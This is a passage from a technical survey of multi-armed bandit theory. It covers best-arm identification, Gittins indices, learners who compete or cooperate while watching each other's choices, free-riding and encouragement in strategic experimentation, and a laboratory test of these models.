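More recently, Zhan, Han and Zhang (2026), in *Does 1/2-Tsallis-INF Also Work Well for Best-Arm Identification?*, studied an algorithm that keeps regret low whether an arm's rewards are random or chosen by an opponent. With random rewards, its error probability after t rounds falls at a rate close to t^(−2), and no learning rate makes it fall faster. Lower learning rates bring the exponent closer to 2 but increase the constant in the algorithm's logarithmic regret, so a constant that hardly matters in a regret bound affects the exponent in the error probability. However, the bound on the error probability includes a factor of about 1/Δ⁸, or 100 million for A and B, so it guarantees little within 10,000 rounds.

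Another approach fixes the error probability δ and minimizes the regret needed to reach it. Yang, Tan and Jin (2024), in *Best Arm Identification with Minimal Regret*, found that the least regret is about the Lai–Robbins constant times log(1/δ), with 1/δ in place of the horizon. For A and B at 1% error, their bound is about 22. But a learner that achieves this minimum as δ shrinks needs a total number of plays that grows faster than log(1/δ). Playing A adds no regret, so the method with the least regret is to play A many times, learn its mean almost exactly, and compare a small number of plays of B with it. In a clinical trial, that would mean few patients on the worse drug but a long wait for the answer.

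Accepting slightly more regret can shorten an experiment. *Optimizing Adaptive Experiments* (Qin and Russo, 2024) considers an experimenter who treats a large population one person at a time and can stop at any point and give everyone else the same treatment. Regret is totalled over the whole population, including people treated after the experiment ends. As regret approaches its minimum, the ratio of the experiment's length to the logarithm of the population grows without limit. If the experimenter instead gives a share s of the trials to the best treatment, regret is at most 1/s times its minimum and length is at most 1/(1 − s) times its minimum. With s = 0.9, regret is at most 11% above its minimum and the experiment is at most ten times as long as the shortest possible. With s = 0.5, both are at most double their minimums.

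A small change to Thompson sampling achieves this. The learner samples from its beliefs until two different arms have ranked first, then plays the first of them with probability s and the second otherwise. Qin and Russo caution that their results suit very large populations, where a better treatment is worth far more than the experiment costs. When the population is small or the gap is barely detectable, it can be better to choose quickly and risk being wrong.

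### The Gittins index for a learner that discounts

A learner with a discount factor has no last round, so it needs another way to weigh trials against the reward given up. It also has a prior, which the calculations above did not use. In the 1970s, John Gittins found a solution that assigns each arm its own index.

Suppose the learner can choose between an uncertain arm and a safe arm that pays a known amount in every round. If the safe arm pays very little, the learner should try the uncertain one, and if it pays a lot, it should not bother. The Gittins index of the uncertain arm is the safe payoff at which the learner is indifferent. As *Rationally Biased Learning* (2017) sets out the rule, a learner should experiment when the index is above the sure payoff and avoid the uncertain arm when it is below. With several independent uncertain arms, playing the one with the highest index in each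 round maximises expected discounted reward. *The Gittins Index* (2025), an overview, notes that the index has many equivalent definitions. One of them is useful for calculation: the index is the highest value, over all rules for when to stop playing the arm, of

(expected discounted reward before stopping) / (expected discounted number of plays before stopping).

If an arm gives a reward of 0 or 1 and the learner considers every probability of getting a 1 equally likely, the arm's expected reward is 0.5. A greedy learner would value the arm at 0.5, but with a discount factor of β = 0.9, its Gittins index is about 0.703. The learner would give up a certain 0.7 per round to try the arm, because it can keep the arm if it turns out to be good and drop it otherwise.

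The index rises towards 1, the highest conceivable reward, as β approaches 1. One simple stopping rule is enough to show this. Let the learner play the arm until its first failure. It plays in round t with probability 1/t, since that is the chance that the first t − 1 plays all paid, and it receives a reward in round t with probability 1/(t + 1). Adding up the discounted terms gives a ratio of

1/β − 1/ln(1/(1 − β)).

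This is 0.677 at β = 0.9 and 0.793 at β = 0.99, and it tends to 1 as β does. The best stopping rule does at least as well, so the index must also tend to 1. At β = 0.99 the index is about 0.870. A patient learner will therefore try an unknown arm over almost any known one, because even a small chance that the arm is excellent adds a lot of expected reward over a very long future.

*A Note on the Equivalence of Upper Confidence Bounds and Gittins Indices* (2019) proves that, for normally distributed rewards, the Gittins index approaches a Bayesian upper confidence bound as the learner becomes more patient (β nears 1). Both then measure the highest mean reward still plausible for the arm.

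The index is optimal only if the game never ends and discounting is constant. *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2015) gives an example with two rounds left and two arms with normally distributed rewards. The learner is more uncertain about the first arm, whose expected mean is 0. A finite-horizon version of the index favours the second arm once its expected mean exceeds about 0.082, but the first arm remains the better choice until the second's expected mean reaches about 0.116. In tests with two arms and short horizons, the index rule and the optimal rule performed almost identically.

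A learner that plays optimally under discounting can still settle on the wrong arm forever. Suppose β is 0.9, the safe arm gives a reward of 0.6, and the unknown arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.8. The unknown arm's index of 0.703 is above 0.6, so the learner tries it. With probability 0.2 this first trial fails. The index then drops below 0.6, and the learner returns to the safe arm for good, losing 0.2 in every later round. Its regret over T rounds grows in proportion to T, like that of a greedy learner. This is still optimal under discounting, because at β = 0.9 the future is worth only about ten rounds, which is too few to justify a second trial after a failure.

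## Rivals who want to out-earn each other and see only each other's choices

A lone learner with a discount factor β of 0.9 will give up a sure reward of up to 0.703 per round to try an arm whose probability of a reward could be anything from 0 to 1. That limit changes if a rival can learn from the choices the learner makes after the trial. Brânzei and Peres worked out how much two learners still explore when they watch each other's choices.

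In the model, Alice and Bob choose at the same time in every round between a safe arm and a risky arm. The safe arm pays 1 with a known probability p. The risky arm pays 1 with a fixed probability that neither of them knows, and both start with the same prior for that probability, with mean m and variance w. Each sees the other's choices but not the other's rewards. Each gives the other's total reward a weight λ, which is −1 for competitors, who care only about their lead, 0 for neutral learners and 1 for cooperators.

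The running example keeps this uniform prior and β = 0.9, so m is 0.5, w is 1/12 and the Gittins index g is 0.703. One success raises the arm's expected success probability to 2/3, and one failure lowers it to 1/3.

If Alice and Bob could not even see each other's choices, each would face the same problem as a lone learner and explore whenever p was below 0.703.

### How copying deters exploration

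Suppose Alice is the first to try the risky arm. Bob can stay on the safe arm in that round and the next, and from then on play whatever Alice played one round earlier. He doesn't need to know her results or strategy. However well she uses what she learns, he gets the benefit one round later.

Call the round of Alice's first trial round 0, and write a₁, a₂ and so on for her expected rewards in the rounds after it. Her expected total is m + S, where

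S = βa₁ + β²a₂ + β³a₃ + …

Bob earns p in rounds 0 and 1, then a₁ in round 2, a₂ in round 3, and so on. His copied rewards are the same as hers but arrive one round later, so they are worth βS, and his expected total is p + βp + βS. Alice's lead is therefore

m − (1 + β)p + (1 − β)S.

Bob's moves only repeat Alice's, so she learns nothing from him and cannot earn more than the best lone learner. As long as p is no higher than g, that learner earns at most g/(1 − β) in total, so S is at most g/(1 − β) − m. Substituting this gives a lead of at most

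βm + g − (1 + β)p,

which is negative whenever p is above (mβ + g)/(1 + β). When p is above g, exploring would lose reward even for a lone learner, and Bob can beat Alice by staying on the safe arm.

The game between competitors is zero-sum and symmetric, so an optimal strategy never falls behind on average. When p is above the limit, a strategy that explores first falls behind, so neither learner explores. In the example, the limit is (0.45 + 0.703)/1.9, or about 0.607. If the safe arm gives a reward with probability 0.65, a lone learner tries the risky arm, but a competitor who tried it would finish at least 0.08 behind on average, whatever she did afterwards.

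In this equilibrium both learners stay on the safe arm, so Bob never copies Alice. But the equilibrium depends on his readiness to copy her. If he were committed to the safe arm whatever she did, she could explore as a lone learner would and out-earn him.

As a result, neither learner finds out whether the risky arm is better. Under the uniform prior, it has a 35% chance of beating a safe arm at 0.65. Brânzei and Peres raise the open question of whether a patent could restore exploration, for example by barring Bob from the risky arm for some rounds after Alice first tries it or by making him hand over part of his reward from it.

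### Why some exploration survives

Bob can copy Alice's choice only in the next round. Alice makes her first trial before she has any results, so Bob learns nothing about the arm from seeing that choice. Her choice in round 1 is the first that can depend on a result, and Bob sees it only in time for round 2. She therefore knows something in round 1 that he does not.

In the example, suppose Alice tries the risky arm in round 0, then plays it again after a success and returns to the safe arm after a failure. She expects 0.5 in round 0. In round 1 she has an even chance of being on the risky arm, which now pays 2/3 on average, or on the safe arm, which pays p. If Bob stays on the safe arm in both rounds, her lead is

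(0.5 − p) + β(1/3 − p/2).

With p at 0.54, Alice loses 0.04 in round 0 but gains 0.057 in round 1, after discounting, which puts her 0.017 ahead. From round 2 she knows at least as much as Bob, so she can earn at least as much as he does from then on. Her lead is positive as long as p is below (3 + 2β)/(6 + 3β), or 0.552.

Bob could instead try the risky arm himself in round 1. But if Alice's trial failed, he is using an arm that yields only 1/3 on average, while she is back on the safe arm. She can stay there for one more round and then copy him. This reply gives her an advantage for any p up to about 0.62. So when p is below 0.552, exploring gives Alice an advantage whatever Bob does, and both competitors try the risky arm in the first round.

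For general priors, Brânzei and Peres state that competitors explore whenever p is below m + βw/2, which is about 0.54 in the example. This threshold rises with the variance w because one result changes a learner's expectations more under a wider prior. One step of their proof contains a sign error, and the corrected argument gives a smaller margin above m, βw/(2 + β(1 + m)) instead of βw/2. It still shows that competitors are not myopic, and the direct calculation for the uniform prior confirms the figure of 0.54.

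In the general proof, Alice tosses a fair coin in round 1 to decide whether to follow her result or play the risky arm again regardless, so Bob learns less from her choice. In the example, she would return to the risky arm after every success and after half of her failures, so if Bob saw her return, he could infer only a 2/3 probability that she had succeeded.

Players explore here only because their rewards are hidden from each other. If Alice and Bob could see each other's rewards as well as choices, they would have the same information after every round. Neither could then expect to out-earn the other in later rounds, so only the current round would matter. Brânzei and Peres conclude that the best strategy in that case is myopic, which means always playing the arm with the higher current mean. In the example, competitors would try the risky arm only if p were below 0.5.

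The upper limit of 0.607 is also higher than it needs to be. The copying argument assumed that Alice might do as well as a lone learner facing a safe arm worth g. But with a safe arm worth p, her expected reward in any round cannot exceed what she would get if she already knew the risky arm's probability and played the better arm. Under a uniform prior, that is (1 + p²)/2. Using this cap, as Brânzei and Peres do in an appendix, makes Alice's lead at most

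(1 + β)/2 − (1 + β)p + βp²/2,

which is negative for p above (1 + β − √(1 + β))/β, or 0.580 in the example.

| What each competitor sees of the other | Explores the risky arm when p is below |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.703 |
| Choices | a limit between 0.552 and 0.580 |
| Choices and rewards | 0.5 |

The answer is not known between 0.552 and 0.580. Brânzei and Peres conjecture that there is a single threshold, with competitors always exploring below it and never above it.

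### More patience, little more exploration

Greater patience makes a lone learner explore more, but it makes almost no difference to competitors.

| Uniform prior | β = 0.9 | β = 0.99 | β close to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone learner explores below | 0.703 | 0.870 | 1 |
| Competitors certainly explore below | 0.552 | 0.555 | 0.556 |
| Competitors never explore above | 0.580 | 0.585 | 0.586 |

The limiting values for competitors are 5/9 and 2 − √2. A competitor can expect her information advantage to last only about one round, because Bob then begins to copy the choices she bases on that information. A longer future gives both of them more time to use the discovery but does not increase her lead.

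A game with a fixed horizon and no discounting makes this especially clear. Bob's copied rewards now arrive late but undiminished, so he misses only Alice's reward in the last round. Everything in between cancels, and her lead is

(m − p) + (her expected reward in the last round − p).

Rewards never exceed 1, so under the uniform prior this is at most 1.5 − 2p. Alice therefore falls behind whenever p is above 0.75, however long the game lasts. In contrast, a lone learner will explore for any p below 1 if the horizon is long enough. The cap of (1 + p²)/2 also applies to Alice's last reward, which lowers the competitors' limit on p from 0.75 to 0.586 at every horizon.

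The loss of reward can be large. When p is 0.8, the risky arm has a 0.2 probability of being better, and its average advantage in that case is 0.1. Knowing its quality in advance would therefore add 0.02 to the expected reward per round, or 200 over 10,000 rounds. A lone learner would gain most of this by experimenting, while two competitors would gain none of it.

### Cooperators explore more than a lone learner

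When λ = 1, being copied no longer hurts Alice, because she values Bob's reward as much as her own. Cooperators can agree on their strategies before the game, but during it they still see only each other's choices.

Suppose p = g, so that a lone learner is indifferent between exploring and staying on the safe arm. Let Alice explore as the best lone learner would, and let Bob copy her with the usual delay. The earlier bound then shows that Alice ends up at least β(g − m) behind Bob. Her expected total is the same as if she had stayed on the safe arm, so the pair gains at least β(g − m), which is 0.183 in the example.

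Exploration is therefore still worthwhile when the safe arm is slightly better than g. Raising p by 0.01 adds at most 0.2 to what the pair would earn by staying with the safe arm, since two learners each collect the extra 0.01 for the equivalent of ten rounds. The gain of 0.183 offsets an increase in p of about 0.009, so cooperators explore at least up to p = 0.712, compared with 0.703 for a lone learner.

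Brânzei and Peres also derive an upper limit from the best possible case, in which one trial puts both learners on a perfect arm for good. Even then, the pair should not explore if p is above 0.974. The true threshold could lie anywhere between the two limits, so the theorem establishes the direction of the effect but gives little information about its size.

### Neutral learners gain by watching

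A neutral learner cares only about its own reward, so it does not mind being copied. Brânzei and Peres prove that if p is below g, then in every Nash equilibrium at least one of two neutral learners eventually explores. The chance that neither has explored by round t falls exponentially with t.

Neutral learners can also learn from each other. When p is below g but above the competitors' threshold, both neutral learners earn strictly more than a lone learner in every perfect Bayesian equilibrium. In the example, this holds for every p between 0.580 and 0.703.

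The proof uses the result about competitors. Suppose Bob earned only as much as a lone learner. He could switch to staying on the safe arm until Alice first explored, then playing as a competitor would. Since p is above the competitors' threshold, he would out-earn her on average whenever she explored. Alice can always ignore Bob, so she earns at least as much as a lone learner, which requires her to explore sometimes. Bob would therefore earn more than a lone learner by switching, so his original strategy was not a best response.

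The two learners therefore cannot always make the same choices in such an equilibrium, since they would then learn nothing from each other. They can do so in a Nash equilibrium that is not perfect Bayesian, where each plays as a lone learner would and threatens to stay on the safe arm forever if the other does anything else. But carrying out the threat would usually hurt the learner who made it.

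Jung, Kannan and Lutz (2018), in *Quantifying the Burden of Exploration and the Unfairness of Free Riding*, show that in a game without discounting, a second learner who sees only how often the first has played each arm can keep its own regret below a constant, however long the game lasts. No lone learner can do this. The result holds if, with high probability, the first learner's regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, as it does under UCB. The first learner must then eventually play the best arm in nearly all rounds, so its most-played arm is a good guide to which arm is best.

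The watched learner in this model ignores the watcher and does not try to mislead it. The result also depends on both learners having the same tastes. If restaurant-goers give different weights to noise and décor, the most popular restaurant may not suit the watcher. Jung and colleagues prove that when tastes differ, the watcher needs to know the others' tastes and rewards to keep its regret from growing logarithmically.

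### When neutral learners try to be misread

Neutral learners can also have a reason to mislead each other. In the turn-taking model of Renault and colleagues, suppose each trial of the risky arm costs 1. A good arm pays 10 with probability 0.3 on each trial, for an average gain of 2 after the cost, and a bad arm never pays. The learners initially believe the arm is good with probability 0.5, and β is 0.9 from one of a learner's turns to its next.

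A lone learner would stop once its belief fell below 0.119, which happens after six failures. Two learners who saw each other's results would also try a bad arm six times in total, although eight trials would be best for the pair.

When results are private, a learner whose trials of an arm have failed can try it again, hoping the other learner will take this as a sign of success. If the other then tries the arm too, the first learner can tell from the other's next choice whether that trial succeeded. The first learner thus gets two results from one trial of its own.

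Renault and colleagues calculate the belief at which this just breaks even. In the example, a learner with belief b pays 1 for a trial that returns 3b on average. If either trial succeeds, the learner can go on to earn 2 per turn from the good arm. A success of its own is useful from its next turn, and a success of the other's one turn later. If the arm is good, the discounted chance of learning this is 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.489. Measured as an average per turn, the gain is

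0.1 × (3b − 1) + 0.9 × b × 2 × 0.489,

which is zero at b = 0.085. After six failures known to both, the belief is 0.105. That is too low for a lone learner to continue but high enough if one more trial would persuade the other to make one as well.

The other learner knows the signal may be a bluff and discounts it. Even so, Renault and colleagues prove that in every Nash equilibrium the learners try a bad arm at least as many times as they would if results were public. They get a sharper result for equilibria without randomisation in which each learner treats a return to the safe arm as proof that the other has had no success. If N is the number of trials that would be best for the pair, the learners make more than N − 2 and fewer than 2N. In the example N is 8, so they make between 7 and 15 trials and may explore far more than is best for them. For some starting beliefs no equilibrium of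 this kind exists, and the learners have to randomise.

Bluffing cannot keep the learners on a bad arm forever. Each may persist because it takes its rival's persistence as a sign of success. But once a learner expects its rival to continue whatever results the rival gets, the rival's persistence gives it no information. The learner then has only its own growing record of failures to judge by, and it eventually gives up.

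### Do the learners end up on the same arm?

In 1974 the economist Michael Rothschild asked whether learners who watch each other's choices eventually settle on the same arm. Brânzei and Peres prove that, with one safe and one risky arm, competing and neutral learners do so with probability 1 in every Nash equilibrium, provided the prior assigns zero probability to the two arms being equally good.

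Neutral learners eventually settle on the same arm. In outline, if Alice plays the risky arm infinitely often, she eventually learns which arm is better, and she keeps playing the risky one only if it is better. Bob sees that she has kept playing it and eventually joins her. If neither plays it infinitely often, both end up on the safe arm.

Competitors are harder to analyse because a learner might stay on a worse arm to avoid revealing the better one to its rival. But one competitor's gain is the other's loss, so they cannot both gain by repeatedly playing an inferior arm. As each learner collects more results, its estimate of the arm's payoff approaches the true value, and at least one of them then has reason to switch.

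Players can settle on the same arm even if it isn't the best one, as Brânzei and Peres point out. Competitors facing a safe arm at 0.65 choose it from the first round, even if the risky arm would have yielded 0.9. With more than one risky arm, whether players settle on the same arm is still an open question in general. Masaki Aoyagi had earlier answered it for neutral learners with two risky arms, under an assumption about the reward distributions.

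Cooperators can fail to settle on one arm even when they know what both arms pay. Suppose the risky arm is known to pay m, which is more than the safe arm's p. Bob plays the safe arm in every fifth round and the risky arm otherwise. Alice always plays the risky arm but threatens to play the safe one forever if Bob departs from his schedule. At β = 0.9, Bob's visits to the safe arm reduce the pair's total payoff by about 2.4 × (m − p), but carrying out Alice's threat would reduce it by 9 × (m − p). Bob therefore keeps to the schedule, and the two strategies form a Nash equilibrium in which he switches arms forever.

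Both learners would be better off if they always played the risky arm, and Alice would only hurt herself by carrying out her threat. The same construction works for any positive λ if β is above 1/(1 + λ). Brânzei and Peres do not rule out that cooperators always settle in perfect Bayesian equilibria, where threats must be credible.

Credible threats can prevent settling if each learner cares more about reducing the other's reward than about raising its own (λ < −1). When both arms are known and β² × |λ| exceeds 1, in one perfect Bayesian equilibrium Alice stays on the worse arm and Bob visits the better one only at fixed intervals. If either breaks the pattern, both move to the better arm permanently. Each would then earn more, but each dislikes the other's gain enough to keep to the pattern.

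## Learners who see each other's results: free-riding and encouragement

Rivals who want to out-earn each other have no strategic reason to explore once each can see the other's rewards, because a discovery helps both equally. Learners who care only about their own reward still have a reason to explore, since a partner's gain doesn't reduce their own, but each would prefer the partner to do it. Economists call this situation strategic experimentation. Because everyone sees each result, information becomes a public good, and each learner is tempted to free-ride by exploring less and relying on information from the others' exploration.

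Bolton and Harris (1999), in *Strategic Experimentation*, extended the two-armed bandit to several learners in this way. They also found what is now called the encouragement effect, which works against free-riding: a learner may explore more today so that others explore sooner. Which effect is stronger depends on how much learners can infer from a single success and on what they can condition their choices on.

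### A model in which one success settles the matter

*Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2004) gives the easiest version to calculate. Each learner has a safe arm, which pays a steady s per unit of time, and a risky arm. The risky arms are either all good or all bad. Bad arms never pay, while good arms pay lump sums at random moments, on average λ times per unit of time, for an average payoff of g per unit of time, which is more than s. Each learner can split its time between its two arms in any proportion, and everyone sees everyone's choices and payoffs. Keller and colleagues give the example of oil companies that can drill at an established site or a new one. There is no prize for being first, so learners affect each other only through the information they produce.

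The learners share one belief p, the probability that the risky arms are good, and a success by any of them raises it to 1. If they have spent a total time A on the risky arms without a success, the odds p/(1 − p) are e^(−λA) times their initial value, no matter who did the exploring.

In one example, the safe arm pays 1 per year, and a good risky arm pays 2 per year in lump sums that arrive once a year on average. The discount rate r equals λ, so a payoff a year from now is worth 37% of an immediate one. The learners start with p at 1/2. If one of them spends a year on the risky arm without success, p falls to 0.27.

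### When to give up

A cutoff is a belief above which a learner uses only the risky arm and below which it uses only the safe one. A myopic learner compares the current payoffs, s and gp, so its cutoff is s/g, or 1/2 in the example.

A lone learner that looks ahead accepts a lower belief. At its cutoff, a little more time on the risky arm must cost exactly as much as it brings in. The cost per unit of time is s − gp. Successes arrive at rate λp, and the first one raises the learner's payoff from s to g for good, which is worth (g − s)/r. A failure brings no further loss, because the learner then stops. Setting the two sides equal,

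s − gp = λp(g − s)/r.

If N learners cooperate to maximise their joint payoff, one success is worth N times as much, because all of them switch to the risky arm. The cutoff is then

p = rs / (rg + Nλ(g − s)).

In the example this is 1/(2 + N), so a lone learner stops at 1/3 and a cooperating pair at 1/4.

A cooperating pair explores more in total than a lone learner, so it is less likely to miss a good arm. A lone learner that starts at a belief of 1/2 gives up after 0.69 years without a success and misses a good arm with probability 1/2. The pair gives up after 1.10 years of combined exploration without a success, or 0.55 calendar years, and misses a good arm with probability 1/3.

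### What a pair does in equilibrium

Keller and colleagues restrict learners to Markov strategies, in which a learner's choice depends only on the current belief. In a Markov perfect equilibrium, each learner's strategy is a best response to the others' strategies, starting from any belief.

The cooperative plan is not an equilibrium of this kind. At a belief of 0.3, a learner who uses the risky arm gives up 0.4 per year and brings 0.3 to each member of the pair, so the pair gains but that learner loses. Neither learner therefore wants to be the last to explore at beliefs below 1/3, where a lone learner would stop.

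In the unique symmetric Markov equilibrium, the learners stop exploring when their belief that the arm is good falls to 1/3, however many of them there are. They explore as much in total as a lone learner would, so they still miss a good arm with probability 1/2.

The pair also takes far longer. In the example, both learners explore full time while the belief is above 0.456. Below that level, each divides its time between the arms, spending 14% of it on the risky arm at a belief of 0.40 and only 0.6% at 0.35. Each learner is willing to explore only because its partner explores so slowly. If the partner were faster, it would be better to wait for the partner's results. Without a success, the pair's belief takes about 4.5 years to fall to 0.35, while a lone learner's takes about seven months. Keller and Rady (2009), in *Strategic Experimentation with Poisson Bandits*, prove for a related model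 that the belief never quite reaches the stopping point, and the same argument applies here.

Both learners still do better than they would alone, since they share the exploration. The expected average yearly payoff is 1.125 for a lone learner, 1.147 for each member of the pair in equilibrium, and 1.192 for each member of a cooperating pair. In equilibrium, each learner therefore gains only about a third of what a partner's information could add.

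The pair can improve on this by taking turns. In one equilibrium of the example, both explore while the belief is above 0.458, then Bob explores alone until it reaches 0.436, and Alice explores alone until it reaches 1/3, which happens after 0.61 years. Bob's expected payoff is 1.190, because he does not explore during the long final stretch, and Alice's is 1.143, for an average of 1.167.

Alice and Bob have to swap the roles of explorer and free-rider at least once. Suppose Alice did all the lone exploring and Bob stopped earlier than she did. Bob's payoff would rise quickly with the belief because he would learn from Alice's results without exploring. At a belief of 0.436, more information would be worth so much to him that he would explore whatever Alice did. Alice would then do better to stop exploring for a while just above 0.436. Keller and colleagues conclude that no Markov equilibrium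 has every learner using a simple cutoff, although each would use one if it were alone.

If the learners swap only a finite number of times, one of them explores last and stops at the same belief as a lone learner would. If they swap infinitely often, in ever shorter turns, nobody is last, and each finishes its turn because the other starts only once the belief has fallen far enough. The pair can then get arbitrarily close to the cooperative cutoff of 1/4, though more slowly than a cooperating pair would. This equilibrium depends on continuous time and has no counterpart when learners can change arms only at discrete times, however close together.

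### When exploration encourages others

Bolton and Harris used a risky arm whose payoff fluctuates continuously around an unknown average, so good and bad news both arrive in small amounts. In their symmetric equilibrium, learners keep exploring at beliefs where a lone learner would stop. Exploring there may produce good news, which makes the other learners more optimistic and leads them to explore too, and the first learner then learns from their results.

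Encouragement requires that exploring now makes others more likely to explore later, and that their later exploration is useful to the learner who went first. The model of Keller and colleagues does not meet the second condition. A learner in that model can encourage a partner only by having a success, but a success shows that the arm is good, so the learner learns nothing new from the partner's later results.

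Keller and Rady restored the encouragement effect by changing the model slightly so that a bad arm also pays lump sums, but less often than a good one. A success then raises the belief that the arm is good without proving it. They prove that in every Markov equilibrium, at least one learner explores at some beliefs below the cutoff where a lone learner would stop.

The encouragement effect can be small. *Overcoming Free-Riding in Bandit Games* (Hörner, Klein and Rady, 2021) gives an example with five learners, in which a good arm yields a reward five times as often as a bad one. A lone learner stops experimenting when its belief that the arm is good falls to 0.455, and the five learners in the symmetric Markov equilibrium stop at 0.450. If they cooperated, they would continue until 0.270.

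Encouragement could be stronger where discoveries build on each other. *Strategic Exploration for Innovation* (Li, 2021) models a setting where exploration adds to public knowledge, while exploitation benefits only the learner who does it. Shared knowledge speeds up further discovery, and the prospect of better innovations later makes exploring now more attractive. Li finds that this feedback can substantially reduce the harm from free-riding.

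### How much of the loss comes from the Markov assumption

Learners who use Markov strategies cannot punish each other for free-riding. If Bob free-rides while Alice explores, Alice's next choice depends only on the belief, so Bob loses nothing beyond the slower learning. Hörner and colleagues dropped the Markov restriction and let learners react to what others had done. They divided time into short periods and studied what happens as the periods shrink.

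The learners' best equilibria rest on the threat that if one learner stops exploring too early, all the others will stop too. Suppose the belief is just above the cooperative cutoff and news moves it only slightly, as in the model of Bolton and Harris. Even after good news, the belief stays in the range where a learner on its own would not explore, so once the others have stopped, the deviator's best choice is to stop as well. A learner tempted to free-ride therefore chooses, in effect, between exploration by everyone and exploration by no one, and it weighs the information from all the trials against the payoff it gives up in its own. A cooperating group makes the same comparison, and Hörner and colleagues prove that such learners can come as close as they like to full cooperation.

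The threat is weaker when a success moves the belief a long way, because the others may then want to explore regardless of what anyone did earlier. In the five-learner example, exploration in the best equilibrium stops at 0.399, which is better than 0.450 but still far from 0.270.

When a single success proves that the risky arm is better, the threat of punishment has no effect on the last trial. If that trial succeeds, all learners use the risky arm forever, and if it fails, they all stop, so nobody can punish anyone in either case. The last trial is therefore worth only as much to a learner as it would be if the learner were alone, and even in the best equilibrium the learners stop at the lone learner's cutoff. The threat works before then, so they can all explore full time until they reach the cutoff. The table compares the outcomes for the pair in the example, starting from a belief of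 1/2.

| | Stops at belief | Years to get there without a success | Average payoff per learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone learner | 1/3 | 0.69 | 1.125 |
| Pair, symmetric Markov equilibrium | 1/3 | never quite | 1.147 |
| Pair, taking turns with one swap | 1/3 | 0.61 | 1.167 |
| Pair, best equilibrium with threats | 1/3 | 0.35 | 1.177 |
| Cooperating pair | 1/4 | 0.55 | 1.192 |

When learners can use threats, they recover about two thirds of the loss in the symmetric Markov equilibrium. The Markov assumption therefore explains why learners experiment slowly in this model, but not why they stop early.

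Dropping the assumption also allows worse outcomes. Hörner and colleagues show that in the worst equilibrium each learner earns no more than it would alone, which is 1.125 in the example. Their theorem establishes what learners could achieve if they all expected the right threats, but not which equilibrium they would play.

### Hiding the results

Hiding results can lead to too much exploration instead of too little. In Renault and colleagues' turn-taking model, learners who see only each other's choices try a bad arm at least as often as they would if results were public, partly because they bluff to keep each other exploring.

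Renault and colleagues regard the bluff as a new form of encouragement, in which a learner gains by concealing bad news. In Bolton and Harris's version, the learner hopes to produce good news that everyone will see.

The chance to learn a partner's private results can also encourage a learner to keep experimenting. Suppose the two learners agree to make a fixed number of trials each, then reveal their results by staying on the risky arm if they have had a success and leaving it if not. A learner that stops early never finds out its partner's results, so it can be worth continuing long after its own failures alone would justify stopping.

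In the earlier example, a lone learner tries a bad arm six times, and a pair would do best to try it eight times in total. However, an agreement to make eight trials each is a Nash equilibrium, and under it a bad arm gets sixteen trials.

This extra exploration helps the learners little because the information reaches them late. The learner who moves first has an expected average of 0.71 per turn under the agreement, compared with 0.70 alone. If results were public and the two alternated for six trials, its expected average would be 0.78.

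Renault and colleagues show that in Nash equilibria of this type, the number of trials can reach about 2.3 times the best number for the pair. These equilibria depend on an implausible reaction, in which one learner leaves the risky arm too early and its partner then stays on that arm forever, even after nothing but failures. If such reactions and randomisation are both ruled out, the earlier limit of twice the best number applies, and the learners come arbitrarily close to it for some parameter values.

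A second force reduces exploration. If the partner has just made several trials and is about to reveal the outcomes, a learner's own trial is less useful because the partner may already have the answer. In the example, if the partner has made three trials and will reveal the results next, the lowest belief at which a trial is worthwhile rises from 0.119 to 0.206. As the number of trials to be revealed grows, this threshold approaches 1/3, the belief at which a trial is worthwhile for its immediate payoff alone.

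### A laboratory test

In *Bandits in the lab*, Hoelzemann and Klein (2021) tested the model of Keller and colleagues on 100 people at a university in Sydney, in groups of two or three. In half of the groups, all members had risky arms of the same type, so one member's success was good news for all. In the other half, the control groups, each member's arm was good or bad independently of the others. Everyone played six games and could see the other members' choices and payoffs.

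The safe arm paid 10 points per second. A good risky arm paid 2,500 points about every 100 seconds, or 25 points per second on average, and participants knew that the arm was good with probability 1/2. The games ended at random after two minutes on average, which plays the part of discounting. A lone learner should stop at a belief of 0.233. Cooperating groups should continue to 0.164 with two members and 0.127 with three. (Hoelzemann and Klein's table of thresholds lists lower values for the groups, 0.103 and 0.054, which do not follow from the formula, but the payoffs they predict for cooperating pairs match 0.164.)

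The control groups can distinguish two theories. In the best equilibrium of Hörner and colleagues, people with a shared arm explore full time down to a belief of 0.233, just as a lone learner would. In the Markov equilibria, some members rest at beliefs above 0.233, and members swap roles.

| | Two, shared arm | Two, separate arms | Three, shared arm | Three, separate arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
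| Share of time exploring, at beliefs where Markov equilibria involve free-riding | 51% | 78% | 51% | 78% |
| Share of time exploring, at higher beliefs where exploring is always best | 68% | 90% | 63% | 93% |
| Participants who behaved as if they had a single cutoff | 29% | 83% | 33% | 79% |
| Share of time with exactly one member exploring | 63% | 20% | 50% | 8% |
| Switches between arms, per person and game | 3.1 | 0.8 | 2.3 | 0.8 |

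The first row covers beliefs from 0.233 to about 0.34 for pairs and 0.36 for groups of three. In this range, people with a shared arm explored about a third less than people with separate arms, which is strong evidence of free-riding. Bad news spreads faster in a shared group, but this cannot explain the difference because the comparison is between people at the same beliefs. Eye-tracking also supports free-riding. In pairs with a shared arm, 61% of a participant's glances at the payoff records went to their own, compared with 87% in the control pairs.

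The last three rows count against the best equilibrium, in which people with a shared arm would use a single cutoff as often as the control groups did. Their behavior looks more like turn-taking. Free information also raised earnings. Pairs with a shared arm averaged 1,236 points per game, compared with 1,031 for control pairs, and groups of three averaged 1,420, compared with 981. The difference is statistically weak for pairs.

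In one departure from every version of the theory, people with a shared arm also explored less at high beliefs, where exploring is best whatever the others do. Hoelzemann and Klein suggest that they were trying to free-ride in the range where the theory predicts it but misjudged where that range was. The results for pairs give this some support, since the shared arm reduced exploration significantly more in the free-riding range than at high beliefs. Groups of three showed no such difference, so a general reluctance to explore when others might do it would fit their behaviour equally well.

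The second departure was at low beliefs. In theory, nobody should explore when the belief is below 0.233, but in the few games that got that far, pairs with a shared arm still spent about half their time on the risky arm, and control pairs about two thirds. Participants responded to failures much more gradually than the theory predicts. The screen did not show the belief, so they had to judge it for themselves. People with a shared arm explored less than the controls here too, so there was no sign of encouragement, and the model predicts none.

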